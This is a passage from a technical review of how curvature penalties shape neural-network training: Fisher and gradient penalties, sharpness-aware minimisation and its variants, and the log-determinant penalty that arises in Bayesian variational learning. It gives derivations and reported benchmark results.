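Lowering the trace therefore lowers an upper bound on the determinant. This bound can be loose. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the geometric mean is 10 and the arithmetic mean is 50.5. The two penalties also weight the eigenvalues differently, so success with the trace penalty is only indirect evidence that penalising the log-determinant would work.

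Their algorithm also avoids second derivatives. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Split the batch into eight equal parts and compute the average gradient gi of each part, using the training labels.
2. For each part, move the weights a short distance against gi, to θ − αgi with α = 0.0001, and compute the loss there.
3. Average the falls in loss, multiply by a strength β and add the result to the training loss.
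4. Differentiate while treating every gi as a constant, and update the weights.

To first order, the loss on each part of the batch falls by α|gi|². Differentiating the fall itself with gi held constant gives the difference between the gradients at θ and θ − αgi, which is approximately αHigi, where Hi is that part's Hessian. The exact gradient of α|gi|² is 2αHigi, so treating gi as constant halves the penalty's strength but barely changes its direction.

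The algorithm uses true labels, so it penalises the average gradient of each part as well as the differences between examples, and it has less effect as the training loss approaches zero. In this respect it resembles the true-label penalty that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested more than their Fisher penalty.

The gains were small but consistent. For a plain convolutional network, test error fell from 8.52% to 7.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.12% to 29.27% on CIFAR-100. For DenseNet, it fell from 4.61% to 4.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.54% to 22.23% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, a wide residual network's top-1 error (the share of images for which its first choice was wrong) fell from 35.52% to 34.99%. That gain is several times the variation between runs, which was about 0.1 percentage points. Each penalised step took 286 milliseconds, about 1.5 times as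 long as an ordinary step, which took 186.

Jia and Su also checked that the penalty lowered their original metric, which fell from −690 to −749 for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Shortening every gradient by about a quarter would lower the metric as much without changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. They rescaled the networks' outputs before measuring, to reduce differences in training loss. This makes shorter gradients a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

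### When in training the penalty should act

The evidence conflicts on when to start the penalty. Jastrzębski and colleagues switched the Fisher penalty on after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 epochs of training with the small learning rate. With later starts, accuracy was lower and the penalty no longer made up for the small learning rate, although a short delay seemed to help. Jia and Su found that their penalty worked best in the middle and late stages of training, and in all their experiments they used it only after the first cut in the learning rate.

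The choice of labels does not seem to explain the difference. In the experiments with a small learning rate, penalising the true-label gradient from the start raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 52.57% to 56.44%, nearly as much as the Fisher penalty did.

Numerical error is a more plausible reason that Jia and Su's penalty failed early in training. They report that their method can produce large errors at that stage, when training is unstable. Their update multiplies one gradient by 1 + β, then subtracts β times another gradient that is almost equal to it. They tried values of β up to 100, which would greatly magnify any rounding error.

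The learning rates also differed. Jia and Su followed published training schedules, which start with a large rate and cut it in stages. The large rate limits curvature at first, and each cut raises that limit, so an explicit penalty has more effect after the first cut. In the start-time experiments of Jastrzębski and colleagues, the rate was too small to limit curvature from the beginning, so the penalty had an effect immediately. If this explains the difference, an explicit penalty is most useful when the learning rate is too low to limit curvature. Both results are consistent with this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

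A separate experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues suggests that the early phase has a lasting effect. They trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with a larger learning rate or smaller batch than the other. They then continued training eight copies of each, all with the lower learning rate or larger batch. Copies of the network that had started with the larger rate or smaller batch were more likely to reach minima with a low Hessian trace. Each group of eight came from a single network, so the experiment had only two starting points per data set.

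The start-time test also has a weakness, because it used the value of α that had worked best when the penalty ran from the start, and a late penalty might need a different strength. A better test would use one penalty with several start times, at both small and tuned learning rates, and choose α separately for each combination. The case for an early start is stronger for noisy labels, since the penalty has little effect on an example once the network has memorised it.

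### Recent uses of the Fisher trace

Many recent papers measure the Fisher trace without penalising it. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates it for language models from 16 texts, using four positions in each and sampling one token from the model's predictions at each position. This takes 64 ordinary gradients and no Hessian-vector products. The paper treats the result as a proxy for flatness, not as the exact Hessian trace. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the trace in reinforcement learning agents and finds it lower and more stable in agents with some weights removed.

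*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) bases a training method on another property of F. If the weights move by a small displacement d, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, which measures how much they differ, is about ½dᵀFd. Its average over random displacements whose entries are independent with variance σ² is about ½σ² times the trace of F. The calculation also works on unlabelled data.

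Other methods use the same gradients for different purposes. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) matches the variance of the gradients across several sources of training data, such as photographs and drawings, instead of reducing it. Nguyen and colleagues try to make released language models hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. On harmful examples, they raise the largest squared gradient length among several parts of a batch and lower the smallest, so that the curvature becomes more uneven and fine-tuning becomes slower.

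*Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) compares SAM with a baseline that penalises the last layer. The penalty is the batch average of (1 − Σpc²)|φ|² times the squared size of the last layer's weights, and it is differentiated through the probabilities. The Fisher penalty holds its drawn labels constant, but here the network can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. With two classes and a confidence of 99%, for example, doubling the last layer's weights quadruples their squared size but cuts 1 − Σpc² by a factor of about 97. The penalty on that example falls by a factor of about 24, although the predicted class stays the same.

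## Sharpness-aware minimisation as an indirect penalty on eigenvalues

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often lowers λ1, although it computes no eigenvalues and no second derivatives. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest loss exactly is impractical, so SAM approximates it with two gradients per training step:

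1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(θ) and move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/|g|.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to θ, and use the new gradient for the update.

As a formula, the update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρg/|g|).

This involves two approximations. The uphill step finds the highest loss only if the loss is linear within the radius, and the update ignores how the step changes with θ. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that, as a result, following the gradient at the estimated maximum may not lower the highest loss nearby. SAM's effect on the eigenvalues therefore has to be derived from the update rather than from the objective that motivated it.

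### Expanding the update

Let u = g/|g| be the direction of the gradient. To second order in ρ, the gradient at the shifted point is

∇L(θ + ρu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + ρHu + ½ρ²∇³L(u, u).

The term ρHu is ρ times the gradient of |∇L|, so SAM contains a penalty on the gradient norm of strength ρ. The last term is ½ρ² times the gradient of uᵀHu with u held constant, so it penalises the curvature along the gradient. If u equals v1 or −v1, then ∇³L(u, u) is the gradient of λ1, and the last term is exactly the gradient of a λ1 penalty of strength ½ρ².

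If u points elsewhere, the last term acts on other eigenvalues. The curvature along u is Σui²λi, where ui is the component of u along vi. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the curvature is 100 along v1, 50.5 halfway between the eigenvectors and 1 along v2. Along v2, SAM would penalise only the small eigenvalue.

The two-weight model f(x) = abx illustrates the size of each term. At (2, 1) the gradient is (1, 2), about 5 degrees from v1. With ρ = 0.1, the gradient penalty adds (0.313, 0.492) to it and the curvature term adds (0.024, 0.018). The sum is (1.337, 2.510), which matches the exact gradient at the shifted point to three decimal places. The curvature term is small here, but only this term can favour one minimum over another, because the gradient penalty is zero at all of them.

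### Oscillation across a valley

Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain why the gradient might line up with v1. They first apply SAM to a quadratic loss whose eigenvalues are all positive. Each step then multiplies the gradient's component along vi by

1 − ηλi − ηρλi²/|g|.

While |g| is large, the last term is negligible and SAM behaves like gradient descent. As |g| shrinks, the last term grows, fastest for the largest eigenvalue, until the factor for v1 reaches −1. The component along v1 then changes sign at every step without shrinking, while the other components decay.

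The weights end up jumping between two points on either side of the minimum, each at a distance of ηρλ1/(2 − ηλ1) from it along v1. With λ1 = 1, λ2 = ½, η = 0.2 and ρ = 1, this distance is 0.11. Once the oscillation is established, each step multiplies any remaining component along v2 by 0.45.

Plain gradient descent oscillates like this only when λ1 is near 2/η. SAM also does so at lower values of λ1, because its uphill step has the same length however close the weights are to the minimum. For the same reason, SAM never settles at the minimum of a quadratic, even though that minimum is the solution to the problem SAM was designed to solve.

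On a quadratic loss the oscillation can't lower λ1. For other losses, Bartlett and colleagues show that one SAM step from either end of the oscillation has two main parts. One carries the weights across to the other side. The other is

−½ηρ²(2/(2 − ηλ1))²∇λ1,

a gradient-descent step on λ1. The squared factor is close to 1 when ηλ1 is small, and the step then matches that of an explicit λ1 penalty of strength ½ρ². In the two-weight model, for example, SAM multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηρ² per step as the weights slide along the valley, just as a penalty with μ = ½ρ² does.

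The theorem on quadratics assumes a random starting point, λ1 > λ2 and a learning rate below 1/(2λ1). That is a quarter of the stability limit for gradient descent, but full-batch training often runs close to the limit. The result on other losses covers a single step from a point where the oscillation is already in place. Bartlett and colleagues also leave open how low curvature relates to accuracy on new data, which they call the most important of their open problems.

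### Full batches lower λ1, single examples lower the trace

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, follow SAM over a whole training run. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, like the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight model, and compare three objectives:

| Loss to minimise | Quantity it favours among the minima |
|---|---|
| Highest loss within distance ρ | Lowest λ1 |
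| Loss after a step of length ρ along the gradient | Lowest smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average loss at distance ρ in a random direction | Lowest trace |

The middle row is surprising because it is the loss that SAM seems to minimise. Near a minimum, this loss is low when the gradient points in the direction of smallest nonzero curvature, because an uphill step in that direction raises the training loss least. An optimiser that differentiated this loss in full would therefore turn the gradient away from v1. SAM instead treats the uphill step as a constant when differentiating, and its dynamics align the gradient with v1. Each of SAM's two approximations alone favours the wrong minima, but together they restore the original aim of lowering λ1.

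With full-batch gradients, SAM first follows ordinary gradient descent until it is close to the surface of minima. It then moves along the surface in the direction that lowers λ1 fastest, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ²). The proof requires a gap between λ1 and λ2, a small η and a ρ much smaller than η.

When each batch contains a single example, SAM lowers the trace. If the network has one output and fits the example, the Hessian of that example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and the gradient points along the corresponding eigenvector. That eigenvalue is therefore the trace of the example's Hessian, and averaging these traces over the examples gives the trace of H.

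Wen and colleagues checked this on a loss with four weights. Full-batch SAM found the minimum with the lowest λ1, and single-example SAM found the one with the lowest trace. Gradient descent on the loss in the middle row found the minimum whose smaller eigenvalue was lowest. The two versions of SAM should also reach different minima in the earlier example of a number times a vector, where lowering the trace raises λ1.

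These results do not cover ordinary training, because it uses batches of intermediate size, where alignment with v1 is not guaranteed. The number of steps is less of a problem. With the common settings η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 1/(ηρ²) is 4,000 steps, and 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 take about 39,000. But these settings hardly meet the condition that ρ be "much smaller" than η, since ρ is half of η.

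SAM is known to work better when it computes the uphill step separately on smaller pieces of a batch. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, attribute this to the noise in the uphill step. The noise adds a sharpness penalty based on the variance of the gradients, and this penalty is stronger when the pieces are smaller.

### A stability limit far from any minimum

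Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM Operates Far from Home*, argue that SAM restrains the largest eigenvalues throughout training, not only in the later part that the theories above describe. They attribute this to a version of the edge of stability.

The formula for quadratics shows how this can happen. The component along v1 shrinks only if its factor stays above −1, which requires

λ1 + ρλ1²/|g| < 2/η.

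Without SAM, ρ is zero and the limit on λ1 is the usual 2/η. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, SAM lowers this limit from 20 to 18.3 when |g| is 10, to 12.4 when |g| is 1 and to 5.4 when |g| is 0.1. SAM therefore lowers the limit while the loss is still high, and lowers it further as the gradient shrinks. If λ1 exceeds the limit, the component along v1 grows, which increases |g| and raises the limit again, so training need not diverge.

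On this account, SAM's effect on λ1 depends on both the learning rate and the radius, and a run can benefit from that effect without reaching a minimum. However, the calculation treats the loss as quadratic, so it gives the limit but does not describe the movement towards flatter regions.

### The third-order equation

Luo and colleagues derived an equation for SAM with ordinary mini-batches that does not assume the weights are near a minimum. It is a stochastic differential equation, which describes training as a smooth drift plus random noise. The drift is downhill on

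L + ρ·E|gB| + ½ρ²·E[uBᵀHBuB],

where gB and HB are the gradient and Hessian on a batch, uB is the direction of gB, and E is the average over batches. As in the expansion of the update, the gradient of the last term treats uB as a constant. An earlier equation by Compagnoni and colleagues stopped at the gradient-length term, and so contained no direct pressure on the Hessian.

The new third-order equation matches SAM's average behaviour over about 1/η steps, with an error proportional to η. It allows ρ to be as large as about η^(1/3), while the earlier equation allows about η^(1/2). Luo and colleagues tested both on a network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2. The new equation followed SAM closely in loss, accuracy, weight size, gradient length and λ1, and the earlier one followed it clearly less closely.

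If the uphill direction differs from v1 by at most order ρ, the last term becomes a penalty on the average of λ1 over the batches. SAM then penalises gradient length with strength ρ and λ1 with strength ½ρ². For ρ = 0.05, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.00125.

Two modified algorithms test whether either penalty could explain SAM by itself. Reverse-SAM takes the first step downhill instead of uphill, which flips the sign of the gradient-length term but not of the curvature term. The other algorithm drops the uphill step and adds ρ|∇L| to the loss. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

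| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 94.8% |
| Reverse-SAM | 94.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.0% |
| SAM | 95.5% |

The margins of error are 0.1 or 0.2 points. Reverse-SAM did no better than SGD, though it should have done as well as SAM if only the curvature term mattered. The gradient penalty recovered only a small part of SAM's gain.

The failure of Reverse-SAM is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues suggest against theories that rely on behaviour near the minima, such as that of Wen and colleagues, because reversing the step also changes how the weights move there. On the one-dimensional loss ½λx², Reverse-SAM comes to rest at a distance ρ from the minimum, where its downhill step lands exactly on the minimum and the gradient is zero. It doesn't oscillate, so it doesn't drift towards lower λ1. The theory of Wen and colleagues therefore doesn't predict that Reverse-SAM will match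 SAM. The experiment does rule out the simpler idea that the sign of the step is irrelevant because SAM works through its quadratic term.

### How well the gradient lines up with v1

Luo and colleagues measured the alignment between u and v1 while training a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SAM. Their score is 1 minus the distance from u to the closer of v1 and −v1, so it is 1 for perfect alignment and −0.41 when u is perpendicular to v1. They describe the alignment as poor and report that SAM did not reduce λ1 efficiently in this network.

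The plotted scores lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.8. By the stated definition, 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees and 0.8 to about 11 degrees. Even at 41 degrees, λ1 has a weight of 0.57 in the curvature along the gradient, and all the other eigenvalues share the remaining 0.43. The alignment is therefore poor for the theory, which requires an error of order ρ, but far better than that of a random direction. These measurements are compatible with a partial penalty on λ1.

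### Eigen-SAM

Eigen-SAM improves the alignment by adding part of v1 to the uphill step. Every 100 training steps, it estimates v1 with five rounds of power iteration. At each step it then splits this estimate into a part parallel to the gradient and a part v⊥ perpendicular to it, and replaces the direction u with

u + αv⊥,

choosing the sign of v1 that makes the smaller angle with the gradient. The rest of the update is the same as in SAM. The five Hessian-vector products add the time of only 0.05 to 0.1 gradients per step, on top of SAM's two.

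Luo and colleagues used α = 0.2 in all reported runs. They gave SGD twice as many epochs as the other methods to equalise computation. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for the networks trained from scratch.

| Network | Data | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
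| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| ViT-B-16, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| ViT-B-16, pretrained | CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.8 |

On two easier datasets of clothing images and house numbers, Eigen-SAM beat SAM by 0.2 or 0.3 points. The gains on CIFAR-100 without pretraining are well outside the margins of error, most of which are 0.1 or 0.2 points, but several of the other gains are not. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, λ1 and the trace were lower at the end of training with Eigen-SAM than with SAM.

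It is less clear that better alignment caused the gains. With α = 0.2, the added part turns the uphill step by at most about 11 degrees and lengthens it by at most 2%. Accuracy also hardly depended on how recent the estimate of v1 was. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, updating the estimate every 1,000 steps, or about every five epochs, gave the same 78.3% accuracy as updating it every 100. Either v1 turns slowly enough for an old estimate to remain useful, or the benefit doesn't depend much on having the right direction. Luo and colleagues do not report a control that adds a random perpendicular vector of the same length, which would have distinguished these explanations.

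Other groups' results are mixed. Eigen-SAM showed no advantage over plain SAM in the Rényi sharpness experiments. *X-SAM* (2026) removes part of the gradient's component along v1, whereas Eigen-SAM strengthens that component in the uphill step. The X-SAM paper reports that SAM tends to reach sharp regions when the angle between the gradient and v1 is below 90 degrees. Since v1 and −v1 are equally valid eigenvectors, that condition means little without a rule for choosing the sign.

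### CR-SAM

Curvature Regularized SAM (*CR-SAM*), by Wu, Luo and Wunsch, adds an explicit curvature penalty to SAM. They developed it after observing that SAM's single uphill step gets worse at finding high loss as training goes on. On 5,000 training images, they measured the rise in loss after one step as a fraction of the rise after 20 smaller steps. This ratio fell throughout training, most of all near the end.

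Over the same period, λ1 and the trace rose at first and then fell, although one would expect the curvature to grow. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to shrinking gradients and propose the normalised Hessian trace, trace(H)/|∇L|, which kept growing. It also had similar values on training and test data, whereas λ1 and the trace could be 50 times as large on test data as on training data.

Minimising this ratio directly would reward long gradients, since |∇L| is in the denominator. CR-SAM therefore adds

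α log trace(H) + β log|∇L|, with α > β > 0,

which lowers both quantities but puts more weight on the trace. In this formula α and β are just two penalty strengths. To avoid second derivatives, the method uses the loss at two shifted points. For a direction v of length one,

vᵀHv ≈ [L(θ + ρv) + L(θ − ρv) − 2L(θ)]/ρ².

Averaging over random directions would give an estimate proportional to the trace. CR-SAM uses only the gradient direction u, so in practice it penalises uᵀHu, the same curvature that appears in SAM's expansion. It is therefore better understood as strengthening SAM's curvature term than as penalising the trace. Each step needs three gradients, two of which can run in parallel.

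CR-SAM was more accurate than SAM in every comparison. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with basic data augmentation on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Data | SGD or AdamW | SAM | CR-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 78.34 | 79.81 | 80.76 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.84 | 83.15 | 84.45 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.94 | 76.48 | 77.64 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 71.25 | 73.51 | 75.28 |

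These leads probably overstate the benefit. On CIFAR, Wu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest test accuracy, and CR-SAM has two more settings to tune than SAM.

Wu and colleagues measured the trace and the gradient length on the test set for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The trace was 32,673 with SGD, 14,176 with SAM and 7,968 with CR-SAM, and the gradient length was 20.0, 11.5 and 8.3 respectively. A test image that the network classifies confidently and correctly adds little to either quantity, so a more accurate network can have a lower test-set trace for that reason alone. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether flatness on the training data improved the accuracy.

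Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, also strengthen the curvature term, by fixing how much the loss may rise during the uphill step instead of fixing the radius. To first order the rise is ρ|g|, so keeping it constant removes the gradient-length penalty and leaves curvature as the main influence. They report higher accuracy than SAM and its variants.

### The 900-model study

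Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied how SAM's radius affects λ1 in combination with the learning rate and batch size b. They derived an upper limit on λ1 at minima where mini-batch SAM is stable:

λ1 ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3),

where Γ is an upper bound on the average gradient length.

The limit on λ1 comes from the noise in SAM's gradients. Near a minimum that fits the data exactly, the part of the noise that grows with ρ makes the expected loss after one step at least 2η²ρΣλi³/(b|g|) times the current loss. Stability requires this factor to be at most 1. Since λ1³ is no larger than Σλi³, λ1 can be at most (b|g|/(2η²ρ))^(1/3). Doubling ρ therefore lowers the limit by 21%, and doubling η lowers it by 37%.

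The derivation assumes squared error and a network that is linear in its weights near the minimum. It also makes the strong assumption that Γ is fixed. In the full-batch oscillation that Bartlett and colleagues describe, |g| is proportional to ρ, so ρ cancels out of the limit.

The experimental evidence for an effect of the radius is stronger. Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. For each combination of architecture, batch size and learning rate, they computed the rank correlation between the radius and λ1, measured when each network was at its highest test accuracy. All 50 correlations were negative, ranging from −0.68 to −0.99 for ResNet-18 and from −0.30 to −0.99 for VGG-19, and 49 were statistically significant. Because the learning rate was fixed within each comparison, it can't explain the fall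 in λ1.

The link to accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy could fall when the radius became too large, even though λ1 generally kept decreasing. Deng and Pang also pooled all the networks of each architecture and correlated accuracy with (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3), the part of the limit that depends on the settings. The correlation was 0.91 for both architectures, so networks with looser limits on λ1 tended to be more accurate. This is the opposite of what the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts, and Deng and Pang don't comment on the sign of the correlation. The learning rate has the largest exponent in the formula, so the result may mainly reflect better accuracy at low learning rates in this grid.

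They then built Taylor-Locality Controlled SAM (TLC-SAM), which adjusts the radius ρ during training. It compares the actual rise in loss during the uphill step with the linear prediction ρ|g|. To second order, the relative error is ½ρuᵀHu/|g|. TLC-SAM increases the radius when a running average of this error falls and reduces it when the average rises. In one run, the radius started at 0.1, stayed between about 0.12 and 0.15 for much of training, and often reached 0.3 after epoch 145.

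For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Method | λ1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 290.5 | 79.89% |
| SAM | 166.6 | 81.08% |
| TLC-SAM | 150.8 | 81.61% |

On the other five combinations of network and data, TLC-SAM and SAM differed by at most 0.21 points. Adding the same controller to Eigen-SAM raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.10% to 78.52% and lowered λ1 from 460 to 428. Both values of λ1 are far above the 290.5 for SGD in the table, although Eigen-SAM targets λ1 directly. The training set-ups probably differed, so comparing λ1 between experiments is unsafe.

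### Depth and the features SAM learns

SAM can also change what a network learns in ways that the theories about λ1 don't cover. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, train linear diagonal networks to separate two classes. These networks multiply each input coordinate by one weight per layer and add up the results, so the two-weight model is the case with one coordinate and two layers. The training loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. When the classes are separable, this loss has no minimum. The loss and its curvature both approach zero as the weights grow, so theories about choosing between minima don't apply.

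With one layer, the weights learned by SAM and gradient descent converge to the same direction, which separates the classes by the widest margin. With two layers, the two methods can differ even on a single training example. If the input is (1, 2), gradient descent comes to rely on the second coordinate, which is the stronger feature. Moon and colleagues first analyse a variant of SAM that shifts every weight by the same amount ρ. If both layers start with the same positive weight for a coordinate, that coordinate's influence grows when the starting weight is above ρ and shrinks towards zero when it is below. With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.5 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second, the network ends up using only the weaker feature.

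Standard SAM has the same final direction as gradient descent if its loss reaches zero, but it can take a different route. The network relies on weaker features early in training, then shifts to stronger ones. Moon and colleagues trace this to the division by |g| in the uphill step. Since real training stops after a finite time, SAM could affect accuracy by changing which features the network has learned by then. The proofs cover only very simple networks, although experiments on real data showed similar behaviour.

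### How much of SAM's gain lower eigenvalues explain

No experiment has isolated how much of SAM's gain comes from lower eigenvalues, but the CIFAR-10 comparison by Luo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large that share could be. SAM improved accuracy over SGD by 0.7 points and the gradient penalty improved it by 0.2, which leaves about 0.5 points for the curvature term and everything else. This split is very approximate because each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 0.2 points.

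The comparison is also hard to interpret. ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, which works better with SAM's finite step than with an exact gradient penalty, so some of the 0.5 points may come from a better gradient penalty rather than lower curvature. But a gradient penalty can itself reduce curvature while errors remain, so some of the 0.2 points may come from smaller eigenvalues.

The data fit poorly with the idea that lower λ1 is the main cause of the gains in accuracy, because accuracy should then rise in proportion to the fall in λ1. In Deng and Pang's results, SAM lowered λ1 by 124 compared with SGD and raised accuracy by 1.19 points. At the same rate, the further fall of 16 with TLC-SAM would add 0.15 points. The actual gain was 0.53, though variation between runs could account for much of the difference. The clearest counterexample comes from the language-model experiments by Singh and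 colleagues, where plain SAM gave the lowest λ1 but the worst loss on new text.

Lower eigenvalues may therefore explain a substantial part of SAM's gain on image classifiers, possibly more than half, but a low λ1 is not enough to produce the gain. Deng and Pang cite a 2023 proof by Wen, Li and Ma that reducing sharpness cannot be the only source of SAM's benefit. Another possible explanation comes from work by Baek and colleagues, described in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which links SAM's resistance to wrong labels to its effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that SAM's minima occupy a larger volume of weight space and have modestly better accuracy, but concludes that this improvement differs in kind from the one that more training data brings. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization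 with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) proves bounds on SAM's error on new data for wide networks, but these do not fully explain why SAM often beats SGD.

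## Bayesian training and the eigenvalues it penalises

In Bayesian training, a penalty on the Hessian's eigenvalues follows from the rules of probability, not from a decision to favour flat solutions as in the previous sections. The penalty is on the trace if the uncertainty about the weights is fixed in advance, and on a log-determinant if that uncertainty is fitted to the data. The log-determinant penalises λ1 only very weakly.

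### Prior, posterior and Gaussian approximations

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, while Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over settings. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data arrive. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/α for every weight, where α is the prior precision. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the network gives to the training labels. Rescaled so that the total probability is 1, the product is the posterior:

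p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−NL(θ) − ½α|θ|²),

where N is the number of training examples and L is the average of minus the log-probability of the labels. The most probable weights minimise L + (α/2N)|θ|², so finding them is ordinary training with weight decay.

In Bayesian model averaging, a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many settings of its weights, drawn from the posterior. One aim is good calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

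The exact posterior of a large network is infeasible to compute, so many methods approximate it with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation trains the network in the usual way, then centres a Gaussian on the solution and uses the curvature there to set its spread. *Laplace Redux* (2021) describes using the result to estimate the uncertainty of predictions and to compare models by their evidence, which is the probability that a model gives to the training data, averaged over its prior.

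Variational learning instead adjusts the Gaussian itself during training. It chooses the mean m and covariance matrix S that minimise

F = N·E[L(θ)] + KL,

where E averages over weights drawn from the Gaussian and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the Gaussian and the prior.

### From a Gaussian to a penalty on eigenvalues

To second order, the average loss under the Gaussian is L(m) + ½trace(HS), where H is the Hessian at the mean. For the Gaussian prior, the divergence is

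KL = ½[α|m|² + α·trace(S) − log det S] + a constant.

Suppose first that every weight has the same fixed variance σ², so that S = σ²I. Then only the mean can change, and dividing F by N leaves

L(m) + ½σ²·trace(H) + (α/2N)|m|².

This is the trace penalty that weight noise produces, plus weight decay.

If training can also adjust S, the terms that contain it are ½[N·trace(HS) + α·trace(S) − log det S]. Their derivative with respect to S is zero when

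S = (NH + αI)⁻¹.

The fitted Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves strongly and as wide as the prior in directions where the loss is flat. Substituting this S back into F gives, apart from terms that do not depend on the weights,

NL(m) + ½α|m|² + ½Σ log(Nλi + α).

The last term is the curvature term in the evidence formula that David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992. It requires every Nλi + α to be positive, which is true at a local minimum but can fail elsewhere if an eigenvalue is negative enough. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem because it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

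The logarithm measures the width of the posterior. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, suppose the data contain 1,000 copies of the single training point and α = 10. Across the valley of minima, the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.022 at (1, 1) and 0.0079 at (4, ¼), where λ1 is eight times as large. The ratio of these standard deviations is 2.83, and the penalty is higher at (4, ¼) by ln 2.83 = 1.04. Along the valley, the standard deviation is 0.32 at both points, the same as in the prior, because the data do not determine where on the valley the weights lie.

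### How weakly the log-determinant presses on λ1

Dividing the penalty by N puts it on the same scale as the average loss L. Its weight on eigenvalue i is then

1 / (2(Nλi + α)),

which is half the posterior variance along vi. The larger an eigenvalue is, the narrower the Gaussian becomes in that direction, and the less the penalty gains from reducing it further.

The table compares the weights for N = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and α = 50. The λ1 penalty has strength ½ρ² with ρ = 0.05, as in the expansion of SAM, and the fixed Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.05.

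| Penalty | Weight on λ = 100 | Weight on λ = 1 | Weight on λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 | 0.00125 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed variance (trace) | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Fitted covariance (log-determinant) | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |

The fitted Gaussian pushes down the eigenvalue of 100 about 12,500 times less strongly than the λ1 penalty does. It mostly pushes down the near-zero eigenvalues of the bulk.

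The penalty's effect on an eigenvalue depends on the eigenvalue's size relative to α/N, here 0.001, where α is the prior precision. For eigenvalues far below α/N, the logarithm is almost linear, so the penalty acts like a trace penalty with variance 1/α. For eigenvalues far above it, a given proportional change alters the penalty by about the same amount, however large the eigenvalue is.

### Effective dimension

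The effective dimension counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. With c = α/N, it is

Σ λi/(λi + c).

An eigenvalue much larger than c contributes almost 1, and one much smaller contributes almost 0. Each term is the fraction by which the data reduce the variance along the corresponding eigenvector, from 1/α in the prior to 1/(Nλi + α) in the posterior.

Differentiating the log-determinant penalty gives the same sum. If every eigenvalue grows by 1%, ½Σ log(Nλi + α) rises by about 0.005 times the effective dimension. In the two-weight example, the effective dimension is just under 1 at both minima because the data determine the product ab but not the two weights separately. It is 0.995 at the flat minimum (1, 1) and 0.999 at the sharp one (4, ¼), so it hardly distinguishes them.

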